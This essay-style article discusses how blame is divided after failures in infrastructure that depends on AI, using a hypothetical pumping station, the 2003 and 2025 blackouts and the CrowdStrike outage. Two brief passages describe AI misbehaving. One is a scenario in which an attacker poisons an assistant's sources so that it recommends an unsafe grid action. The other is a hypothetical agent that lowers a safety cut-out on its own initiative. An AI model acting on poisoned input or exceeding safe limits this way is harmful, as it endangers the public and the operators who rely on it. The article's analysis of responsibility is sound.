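# Blame allocation after failures in AI-dependent infrastructure

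## What counts as blame when a large system fails

Blame allocation is the division of responsibility for a failure among the people and organisations that contributed to it. It matters most for large shared systems such as power grids, airlines' computers, payment networks and cloud services (computing that firms rent over the internet), because their failures usually have many contributors. Investigators, courts, regulators and the public each divide responsibility in their own way and often disagree.

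AI has increased the number of parties that may contribute to a failure. In AI-dependent infrastructure, meaning services that rely on AI systems for their operation, maintenance or defence, these parties may include the operator that runs the service, the developer that trained the model, and any number of suppliers and contractors between them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a security research survey from Australia's national science agency, reports that the organisations running such services are adopting AI faster than they are learning to check it.

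### How a small fault spreads

A cascading failure is one in which a component's breakdown overloads or disables others in turn. In a hypothetical town, three pumps, A, B and C, supply the water. At night the town draws 90 units, 30 from each pump. Each pump can deliver 50 before a protective cut-out stops the motor, so any two can meet the night demand at 45 each. The cut-out allows a slight overload for four minutes and a large one for a few seconds.

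Four parties have reduced that margin. A supplier sold the water company a controller for pump A without testing how its software handles a brief voltage dip. A maintenance contractor overhauled pump B in the spring and left its cut-out at 40 instead of 50. The water company, the infrastructure operator, cut the night shift from two people to one some years ago, and its written procedure requires the person on shift to try restarting a stopped pump before doing anything else. The fourth party is the front-line worker on that shift.

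At three one morning the voltage dips and the controller shuts down pump A. Pumps B and C go to 45 units each, which is more than pump B can carry at its wrong setting. The worker has four minutes and spends them on the restart. Closing the valve to the factory district would have cut demand by 20 units and brought pump B down to 35, but that needed a second worker or a different procedure. Pump B stops, leaving pump C with all 90 units. Pump C has no fault, but the load makes it cut out within seconds, and the town has no water for eleven hours.

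In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained such chains by two properties of the system. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways that nobody anticipated in the design, the procedures or the training. It is tightly coupled when its processes cannot be delayed, its steps must happen in one order, and spare equipment and people exist only where the designers put them. Complexity lets small failures combine, and tight coupling lets the result spread before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when a teacher is absent, someone finds a substitute and the term goes on. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled. The pumping station, with its four minutes of slack, is also tightly coupled, although it is not especially complex.

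Perrow developed his theory of system accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures coincided. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow thought that such accidents were rare but inescapable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In the purest case, no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong.

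Perrow regarded component failure accidents, which people could have prevented, as vastly more common than accidents no one could have prevented, so there is usually blame to allocate. He attributed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes. He also came to doubt how far failures spread from one system to another. Some computers did fail when the year 2000 arrived, after a great deal of repair work, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. But Thapa and colleagues argue that shared software and common AI models can now carry a failure between organisations that have no physical connection.

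*Human error* (2000), written for doctors by the psychologist James Reason, sorts the contributions differently. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is immediate and usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by earlier decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they may lie dormant for years. Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when holes in many slices line up. In the town, the wrong cut-out setting, the thin night shift and the restart-first rule were all latent conditions, in place since the spring. The worker's four minutes come closest to an active failure, though the worker was following the rule.

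Reason's distinction matters in practice because an inspector can find and remove a latent condition beforehand, whereas nobody can easily foresee the exact form of the next active failure. Yet the worker is the most likely to be blamed. Reason's explanation was that blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, that it suits managers to separate the two, and that it is legally more convenient, at least in Britain. Perrow added that it is cheap, since a company that blames its operators need only retrain or replace them and can leave the system as it was. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the extreme case, a human who absorbs blame for a system they had little control over. The investigator's choice of accident model also matters because, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the model's assumptions shape what the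 analysis finds. The domino model of the 1930s pictured an accident as five falling dominoes, four of them concerned mainly with the person, so an investigator using it would probably stop at the worker and never examine the shift roster.

These arguments do not justify abolishing blame. Reason cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless, and he wanted organisations to agree on how to tell these from the blameworthy ones. He and Perrow differ on what can be judged. Reason held that inspectors can find latent conditions, so blame can extend to people who failed to look for them. Perrow held that no one can foresee some combinations of failures, which leaves only the decision to build and run such a system to judge. He thought society should abandon or scale back some of these systems.

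### Cause, fault, accountability and liability

Much of the disagreement after a failure comes from the word "responsible", which has many senses. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* illustrates this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety, drank, was responsible for the loss of his ship and was, in his doctors' opinion, responsible for his actions. Four senses matter most for infrastructure, and a party can be responsible in any one of them without being responsible in the others.

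A cause is a contribution without which the failure would not have happened, or would have happened differently, whether or not anyone did wrong. All four parties in the town, including the worker, are causes. Calling one of them *the* cause requires a further judgement. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg to argue that people make this judgement largely by asking whose conduct departed from what they expect in the circumstances. People may therefore see an executive who neglected a duty as a main cause of an oil spill even if the rig's crew contributed more.

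The "without which" test also fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a second contractor had set pump C's cut-out to 40 as well. Either wrong setting would then have brought the station down, and each contractor could truthfully say that the town would have lost its water anyway. Thompson replies that if this excuse cleared one of them it would clear both, and nobody would be responsible. The usual fix, which he took from Hart and Tony Honoré, counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. On that test both contractors are causes.

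Fault is falling short of the care or conduct that was owed. The worker was a cause without fault. Now suppose the maintenance contractor had also signed off a yearly inspection of pump C that it never carried out. The contractor would clearly be at fault, but the lapse would have contributed nothing to the failure because pump C was sound. Ignorance excuses some people and not others. The water company's managers did not know that pump B's setting was wrong. Thompson's account does not require them to have foreseen that particular mistake, only that they should have known mistakes of that kind were probable. A company that never checks a contractor's settings after an overhaul has little defence.

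The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, following Feinberg, holds that people are to blame for something only if they caused it and were at fault. By that measure, the contractor is to blame for the cut-out but not for the missing inspection, and the worker is not to blame at all.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, described accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences, although the possibility of them is enough. The water company has to answer to its regulator for the whole night, including the behaviour of software that it did not write. If the software's supplier publishes a frank account on its website, it is being transparent, but it is not accountable until some forum can question it and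 act on the answers.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to submit to a sanction. Suppose the water company's licence requires it to pay every household a fixed sum for each hour without water, whatever the reason. This is a form of strict liability, meaning liability without any need to prove fault, so the company would have to pay even if it had done everything right. Suppose also that the supplier's contract contains a liability cap, which limits what it can be made to pay to the price of one controller. The supplier then pays almost nothing despite being at fault. Moral and legal shares can also differ more subtly. Thompson (2004) pointed out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one person can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

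### The problem of many hands

These distinctions help when there are four parties and the facts are clear, but real failures can involve hundreds of people, most of whom contributed a little. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in governments, where many officials contribute in different ways to each decision, and called it the problem of many hands. Punishing individuals tends to catch people who could not have prevented the outcome, while punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally excused.

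Thompson believed that investigators give up on individuals too early, and that the tests of cause, ignorance and compulsion can show that more people are responsible than is usually supposed. But he conceded that the sum of every individual's fault may still look small beside the damage. In the town, the faults are a wrong setting, untested software and a saving on wages, and none of them seems as grave as a hospital without water for eleven hours.

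Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her point that the most visible cause of a mishap often lies far from where people made the decisions that led to it. She found many hands at four levels. No one person in a software company is responsible for every development decision. Separate teams write separate parts, often on top of code from outside. Programs depend on other programs. And when software controls machinery, it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed.

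The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the contributing factors. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

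Machine learning increases the number of people involved. Different people may choose the data, define the task, and train, deploy and monitor the model. Many of them start from a model that another company trained for general use, which also had many contributors. Cooper and colleagues think part of the blame may lie with that model's developer if it never made clear what the model was suitable for. They also describe tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve, so complexity alone may not excuse a company.

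### Three ways AI can contribute

AI can be involved in a failure as a component that breaks, as an agent that acts, or as a source of change or pressure that people respond to. All three are possible in the pumping station case.

In the first case, AI is a component of the system. Pump A's controller, for example, might contain a trained model that misclassifies the voltage dip as a burst pipe. The model is then another faulty part, though more people helped produce it than most parts. AI that only advises also belongs here. Thapa and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps the staff of an electricity grid by drawing on manuals and incident reports. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator carries it out. Thapa and colleagues expect that it would be unclear how responsibility divides between the operator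 and the vendor, even though the operator took the last step.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as changing code or settings, with little or no step-by-step human approval. Suppose an agent with authority over the station's settings lowers pump B's cut-out to 40 to reduce wear, which is exactly what the contractor did. The contractor can be at fault, but Cooper and colleagues hold that a computer cannot, any more than a bullet can be to blame for a shooting. Blame must then fall on whoever gave the agent its authority or, if those who argue for a responsibility gap are right, on no one. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of such systems, warn that one agent's error can spread to others that depend on it, and that a small mistake early in a long task can compound without the user noticing.

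AI as a source of pressure is the easiest of the three to misdescribe, because the failed system may contain no AI. AI tools lower the cost of attacks and, as Thapa and colleagues put it, reduce the time that defenders have to respond. Suppose the water company, fearing such an attack, orders an urgent security update for pump B, and the contractor, working fast, leaves the cut-out at 40. Without AI there would have been no rush and no mistake that night, so AI is a cause. The faults are still human, because somebody decided to skip the check afterwards. A newspaper that called this an AI failure and an engineer who called it a maintenance error would each identify a real cause, but they would place the blame differently.

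People were involved in nearly every important decision in past failures of grids, software and contracted services, so the first question to settle is what those failures predict about cases where an AI agent made some of the decisions. The second is whether sharing blame makes people less careful. Thompson thought that sanctions lose their force when they miss the acts people could reasonably believe they were responsible for. In the town, the supplier loses the price of one controller, the water company pays for a failure that it did not cause alone, and the worker may lose a job for following the procedure. It is not obvious that any of them has a strong enough reason to act differently next time.

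## Cause and fault in two power grid collapses

A real grid failure has far more contributors than the pumping station did, and investigators of two major blackouts dealt with them differently. On 14 August 2003, a cascading failure that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The investigators named the companies involved and counted the rules each had broken, but no authority could fine them. On 28 April 2025, another cascade blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The investigators found many causes and left the question of responsibility to national authorities, who are still working on it. Neither group listed AI among the causes, so both cases show how people divide blame when only people and ordinary machines are involved.

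### Ohio, August 2003

When a transmission line drops out, its power moves at once to the remaining lines, which heat up, expand and sag. If the trees underneath are too tall, current jumps to them and a protective relay disconnects the line. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the system always be able to survive the loss of any one element. In 2003, operators had thirty minutes after such a loss to return the system to a state that could survive another.

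The trouble started at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The April 2004 final report of a joint task force set up by the US and Canadian governments reconstructed the afternoon. From about 12:15, bad data crippled the software that the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional body that monitored FirstEnergy and its neighbours, used to estimate the state of the grid. At 13:31 a FirstEnergy generating unit on Lake Erie shut down. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled, and the operators had no sign of this. The company's computer staff knew servers were failing and restarted them, but did not make sure the control room knew the alarms were not working.

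Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. All three were within their rated load, and the first was at only 44% of its rating. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the reports because their own screens looked normal. By about 15:45 they had begun to understand the problem. The only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did so, and the task force thought it might already have been too late. Just before 16:06 the overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnected, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. About seven minutes later, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

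FirstEnergy's control room had an hour between the first tree contact and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, compared with four minutes at the pumping station. That longer interval explains why the task force spent so much effort on what the staff could see.

### Seven breaches and no fines

The task force put the causes into four groups. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had never properly understood how weak the Cleveland–Akron area was. FirstEnergy lost track of the state of its own system that afternoon. It had let trees grow too tall under its lines. MISO and its eastern neighbour PJM, the coordinators who should have been monitoring the wider grid, gave little useful help as the failure developed.

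It then counted seven breaches of the operating rules of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body. FirstEnergy committed four. It did not restore a safe state within thirty minutes, warn its neighbours or use its analysis tools, and it had not trained its operators well enough. MISO committed two by failing to alert other coordinators and by relying on outdated data. MISO and PJM shared the seventh because they had no procedure for handling a problem near their shared boundary.

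Trees were among the main causes, but they are not on the list of breaches because NERC had no definite rule on how far to cut them back. FirstEnergy was still at fault in the ordinary sense, since any company that runs high-voltage lines has a duty to its neighbours to keep the space beneath them clear.

General Electric had supplied the alarm software, and its engineers later traced the stall to a flaw that appeared only when two processes wrote to the same data at the same moment. The flaw was certainly a cause, but the task force directed its criticism at FirstEnergy, which had no procedure for checking that its monitoring tools still worked. This seems fair, because a tester could easily have missed the flaw, while a company can check with little effort whether its alarms are running and needs to do so whoever wrote the software.

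None of the seven breaches carried a penalty because NERC's rules were voluntary. Utilities had founded NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout in the north-east, and it could enforce its rules only through publicity and persuasion. The regional councils that checked compliance got their money from the companies they checked. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulated transmission prices and access but had no clear power over reliability. By then, Congress had been considering proposals for binding rules for several years, following large failures in the western states in 1996.

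The task force's first recommendation was that Congress make the standards mandatory and attach penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, which required FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. FERC gave the role to NERC in 2006. The first 83 standards, including one on trees, became binding in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

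An early test of the 2005 law came in February 2008, when an engineer at a Miami substation switched off protective relays while looking for a fault, and a large part of Florida lost power. Florida Power & Light blamed the engineer's mistake, but the company agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million. The law did not apply retroactively to FirstEnergy, which never paid a fine under the reliability rules for the 2003 blackout. In 2004 FirstEnergy settled shareholder suits for about $90 million, a sum that also covered claims over a damaged nuclear reactor and corrected accounts. Its customers could expect much less, because US courts usually limit what a utility owes them for an interruption.

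### Iberia, April 2025: too much voltage

In Ohio too much power crowded onto too few lines. In Spain many lines were carrying too little.

A transmission line repeatedly stores energy in the electric field around it and returns it to the grid. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow, which does no work, reactive power. A heavily loaded line uses up reactive power, while a lightly loaded line produces a surplus that raises the voltage unless something on the grid absorbs it. Shunt reactors, which are very large coils, can absorb it when operators switch them on, and so can generators. Conventional power stations can adjust how much they absorb as the voltage changes, but many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed a fixed proportion of their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

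A generator also has a protective device that disconnects it when the voltage gets too high. This protects the generator but raises the voltage on the rest of the grid, because the generator no longer absorbs reactive power and the lines that carried its output now carry less. The remaining generators are then closer to their own voltage limits.

Spain's safety margin against overvoltage was thin. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation from the association of European grid operators, the upper limit on 400-kilovolt lines was 435 kilovolts in Spain and 420 in Portugal. Marina Serrano, head of AELEC, the association of Spain's large electricity companies, told an inquiry in the lower house of parliament (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) that some protective devices begin to act at just 5 kilovolts above the Spanish limit.

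The voltage began to swing noticeably at about 10:30. Shortly after noon, power surged slowly to and fro across the grid in two oscillations. Spanish and French operators damped them with measures they had agreed beforehand. These measures also reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, although it stayed within the limits. Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, had to disconnect some of its reactors. It also asked a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start up, which according to Serrano would take about an hour and a half.

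At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to connect the rest by hand, and they ran out of time.

At 12:32:57 a generator's transformer near Granada tripped and the grid lost 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts of solar power around Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 megawatts across five provinces. In twenty seconds it had lost about 2,000 megawatts, all of it in Spain. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 its alternating-current links to France and Morocco opened. Automatic defences cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. Here it could not help, and cutting demand reduces the load on the lines even further. According to Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00.

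Only 24 seconds passed between the first trip and the separation from France. No front-line worker could have done much in that time, so the decisions worth judging all came hours or years earlier.

### What the panel found and what it left alone

The panel found no single root cause. The causes it listed include the narrow gap between Spain's voltage limit and the level at which generators disconnect, renewable plants that did not respond to voltage, and manually switched reactors. Some conventional generators had also failed to follow a rule requiring them to absorb a set amount of reactive power at least 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how quickly they should respond, and generators faced no financial penalty for missing the target. Many plants had protective settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Small solar installations, such as those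 on roofs, also disconnected.

Nearly all of these are latent conditions in Reason's sense, and together they involve every party. The generating companies had chosen the settings, Red Eléctrica operated the reactors, and the regulator had accepted that voltage might occasionally reach 435 kilovolts.

The panel stated that it did not intend to allocate or imply liability, which was a matter for the competent national authorities. Its membership is one reason to think this was wise. Of its 49 members, 30 came from European and national regulators and 19 from grid operators and regional coordination centres. Spain's grid operator and its regulator were both represented, but the generating companies had no seats. The two chairs came from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. Such a panel was well placed to reconstruct the sequence of trips, but Spanish generators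 would have had good reason to object if it had also found them at fault.

Because the report did not assign fault, the parties did so themselves. On the day of publication, Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that the report confirmed the company had not failed. It said that at least nine generators had disconnected when they should not have, while the rules require the grid to survive the loss of one, and that several conventional plants had absorbed less reactive power than the rules demanded. It cited simulations by panel members from outside the company in which the blackout did not happen when those plants absorbed more.

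Serrano used the panel's simulations too. She took them as proof that the grid had needed a larger reserve of absorbing capacity, which was Red Eléctrica's job to provide, as the only party with a view of the whole system. The day before the blackout, Red Eléctrica had judged that it needed ten conventional units. One became unavailable, and it operated with nine, although according to Serrano other plants in the same area could have replaced the missing unit. Conventional generation on the day of the blackout was at its lowest of the year. Serrano also told the inquiry that several plants had disconnected because of high voltage on 22 April, and that some of them were among the first to disconnect on 28 April.

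Both readings of the simulations can be correct. If more absorption would have prevented the blackout, then the plants that absorbed too little and the operator that scheduled too few plants were both causes. The real dispute is over which side fell further short of its obligations, which a simulation cannot settle and the panel did not. Red Eléctrica's conclusion that nothing in its conduct could have caused the blackout goes beyond what the panel found, and so does AELEC's claim that the operator's planning was the main cause.

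The Spanish government had already criticised both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power plants. In June 2025, its committee reported that the grid had lacked enough capacity to control voltage. Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible, said that Red Eléctrica had not scheduled enough, or that the scheduled plants had not delivered what they were paid for, or both. The government also denied that its energy policy, which relies heavily on renewables, had made the grid vulnerable, according to *The Citizen*'s *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026).

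The panel's 49 experts worked for a year and identified no culprit, which is the obvious complaint about it. *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026), in the Catalan newspaper Ara, linked the unsettled question of responsibility directly to the panel's finding of many causes. In April, Cani Fernández, then president of the CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator, told a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) in reply that the panel's job was technical. She said it neither assigned responsibility nor interpreted the rules, and that the regulator would deal with breaches in separate proceedings. That is a good answer as long as those proceedings take up the question of responsibility.

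### Why investigators keep learning apart from blame

The practice of separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame is best established in aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. It is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", and any proceedings that do so must be separate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the text.

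Under US law, no part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an accident may serve as evidence in a suit for damages arising from it. Lawyers can still use the factual record that the board's staff compile, such as measurements and recorder data, and they can question investigators about what they saw, but they cannot show a jury the board's opinion on the probable cause.

The usual argument for the separation is that people speak more freely when their words will not be used against them, and some evidence supports this. The American system also has a practical reason, which is that the board relies on engineers lent by airlines and manufacturers, who know the equipment best. Companies would hesitate to lend them if the result could decide a lawsuit.

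Investigating cause also has a different purpose from investigating fault. Someone trying to prevent the next accident should list everything that would have helped, even if nobody was to blame for its absence. Automatic reactors would probably have helped Spain, but that does not mean anyone was at fault for not installing them by 2025. Investigators would make fewer recommendations if they feared that each one would be read as an accusation.

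The separation has drawbacks. Injured people may have to pay their own experts to establish what a public body has already concluded. It also depends on another body to judge fault. In aviation one usually can, because the regulator can fine an airline or withdraw its licence, prosecutors can bring charges and courts can award damages. In the North American electricity industry of 2003, nobody had comparable powers over reliability. The closest the public got to a judgment was the task force's report, which named companies and their breaches. If the task force had kept to Annex 13, there might have been no official finding that FirstEnergy broke the rules, and it would have been harder to argue for binding rules.

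### The charges in Spain

In Spain, the CNMC has the power to punish. On 17 April 2026 it opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for a possible "very serious" failure to carry out its duties as operator, and against 19 power plants belonging to Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol for "serious" breaches. By June there were over a hundred cases. Fines for the most serious category can reach €60 million, Ara reported a few weeks after the blackout, when Fernández first raised the prospect.

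But the CNMC has separated fault from cause as firmly as the panel did. In a press release of 24 April, CNMC (2026) stressed that the charges do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, because it had many origins. Some of the charges concern conduct on other days. Ara reported that the regulator classed the 19 plants' breaches as no higher than serious because they had not put supply at risk.

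Nissenbaum's test of blame requires both cause and fault, but the panel has dealt only with causes and the CNMC is dealing only with faults. A company may therefore be fined for a wrong setting without any official finding on whether that setting contributed to the collapse on 28 April. This may be hard to avoid. A regulator can prove a breach from records, but proving that one plant's breach, among dozens, was decisive would require simulating the grid without that breach, and the company's lawyers would contest the simulation's assumptions.

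Critics could also object that the CNMC played a part in the events, because it approves the operating procedures, including the one on voltage control. Fernández told the committee that the regulator had asked Red Eléctrica for proposals in 2020, received a first version in 2021 and approved the reform in June 2025, two months after the blackout. She insisted that the old procedure had been binding and sufficient. In its defence in May, Red Eléctrica (2026) asked the CNMC to drop the case, complained that the charge was too vague to answer and alleged a conflict of interest at the regulator. Depending on the case, either the CNMC's council or the energy ministry makes the final decision. A decision by the ministry would also be awkward, because the state is the largest shareholder in Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

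The possible fines have shrunk as the cases advance. In June, when Fernández's term ended, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put those still undecided at €558 million. The first proposed fines, which the CNMC had calculated by early December, are for minor infringements. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) gives the maximum for each as €600,000. The regulator may also downgrade some serious cases to minor ones, and only three cases were ever classed as "very serious", according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Redeia and Iberdrola face two of those three.

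The CNMC expects to close about fifty files in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The legal limit for the gravest cases is eighteen months, so a decision on the operator could come as late as October 2027, two and a half years after the blackout. In November the CNMC also cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for its 2025 operations by 84%, because of its heavy use of gas plants to steady the grid and its poor forecasts, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). This puts the operator in a difficult position, because it also faces a charge over the April blackout, and the generators accuse it of having scheduled too few conventional units, which include gas plants.

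Technical changes have begun before the verdicts. The new voltage procedure came into use in the spring of 2026, and Serrano told the inquiry that the CNMC had since proposed starting exceptional measures at 420 kilovolts. In a separate report on the restoration of power, the regulator called the recovery swift but found that nobody had fully tested the process and that some plants in the emergency plans were unavailable (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The government has been slower. In October the European Commission opened a case against Spain because it still had no plan for electricity emergencies nine months after the deadline (El Español, 2026, *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación*).

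The courts will have to consider cause and fault together, since a claimant normally has to show both. Many insurers filed claims within a year of the blackout to keep their rights from lapsing. The consumer group OCU has begun a conciliation procedure against Red Eléctrica and the electricity companies. It estimates the compensation at about €17 for an average urban household (Economía Digital, *La Justicia admite la conciliación de la OCU contra Red Eléctrica*, September 2026), an amount few people would go to court alone to recover.

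Repsol has brought the largest claim so far, suing Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for €120 million. The three companies supplied electricity under contract to its refineries, which had to switch to emergency operation when the grid went down. Repsol has also named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable. An earlier suit by Repsol's subsidiary Petronor ended with an order for Iberdrola to pay €17.88 million (Irigoyen, 2026, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*). But Repsol also owns some of the plants that the CNMC charged in April. If the defendants can show that those plants helped to push up the voltage, the court will have to decide how much of the loss Repsol caused itself. People in the industry expect the litigation to last more than two years.

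## Who pays after a software outage

The Spanish lawsuits have barely begun. American courts have heard many claims after large outages and rejected most of them without deciding whether anyone was careless. Several rules lead to this result. A contract may limit what a supplier has to pay, a federal statute may bar claims under state law, or a court may find that a company owed no duty to the person it harmed. Courts also generally refuse to compensate people for lost money alone. A claimant who can show gross negligence, meaning carelessness so serious that many legal systems refuse to let a contract excuse it, can overcome some of these rules. Lawsuits over the crash of 19 July 2024, which disabled millions of Windows computers, have tested nearly all of them.

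### The update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company based in Texas, sells Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows machines, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its Falcon program at length, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Several times a day, it also sent out small configuration files that told Falcon which new patterns of behaviour to look for. These files went to every customer at once, whichever version they had chosen.

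The company published its analysis of the crash in August 2024. Early that year it had added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels through which Windows programs pass data to each other. This used a new type of file that could specify 21 values to compare, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every earlier file accepted anything in the last position. The file that went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read the missing value, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed Windows.

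CrowdStrike had an automatic check for such files, but the check also assumed that 21 values would arrive, so it passed the faulty one. The company relied on this check and on earlier successes. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing every time they restarted, and staff usually had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud outages, estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

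The part of Falcon that failed was ordinary code, and no AI agent was involved. The machines crashed separately after receiving the same file, so the failure did not begin as a cascade. Cascades followed inside the organisations that depended on those machines, and the most expensive one made public was at Delta Air Lines.

### What a cloud customer ordinarily receives

The first place to look for compensation is the contract. Suppliers of cloud services and security software usually promise a certain level of service, offer a discount if they miss it, exclude liability for lost profits and cap their other liability at a multiple of the fees.

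An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, shows how little this can come to. On 20 October 2025, two copies of an automated program that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, interfered with each other. One copy had fallen behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Customers in Amazon's northern Virginia region could not reach the database for more than two and a half hours. Other Amazon services depended on it, and full recovery took about fifteen hours. The flaw was in the timing, like the one in FirstEnergy's alarm software.

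Amazon promised in its published terms that the standard DynamoDB service would be available 99.99% of the time each month. October has 744 hours, so an interruption of 2.6 hours reduces availability to about 99.65%. For anything between 99% and 99.99%, the customer gets a credit of 10% of that month's bill for the service. A shop that paid $2,000 a month for the database and lost $50,000 in sales could therefore ask for $200 off a later bill. The credit would have risen to 25% only after almost seven and a half hours of interruption. The credit is the customer's only remedy under the availability promise. Amazon's general agreement excludes lost profits and caps the company's total liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous twelve months. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but most accept the published ones.

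There is a reasonable case for such caps. The supplier does not know whether a given machine is running a school library or an airline's crew schedule, while the customer does and can prepare accordingly. A supplier's mistake can also hit all its customers at once. The estimated $5.4 billion in losses for the Fortune 500 alone exceeds CrowdStrike's revenue of about $3.1 billion in the financial year before the crash. Without caps, a company in that position would either charge far more or go bankrupt, leaving its customers to collect only a fraction of their losses.

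The weakness in the case for liability caps is that a cap usually applies regardless of how careless the supplier was. A supplier that tests nothing owes the same as one that tests thoroughly and is unlucky. The law addresses this with an exception for gross negligence, which is central to Delta's lawsuit.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting the journeys of 1.3 million passengers. Its hubs stood still for hours and its operations took five days to recover, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. Delta puts its loss at $500 million. In August 2024 it told investors that it had lost $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation to customers, and spent another $170 million on costs such as customers' expenses and crew. It saved about $50 million on fuel.

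Delta sued CrowdStrike in Fulton County, Georgia, in October 2024, alleging breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud, a product defect and unfair business practices. CrowdStrike asked the judge to dismiss the case. NBC Philadelphia reported that CrowdStrike argued the contract limited its liability and capped damages, and that Georgia's economic loss rule prevented Delta from turning a breach of contract into a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. CrowdStrike's outside lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that he expected the cap to limit Delta's claims to single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

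Winning on the contract alone would therefore do little for Delta. Georgia courts, like those of many other states, generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so a finding of gross negligence could allow Delta to recover the full amount.

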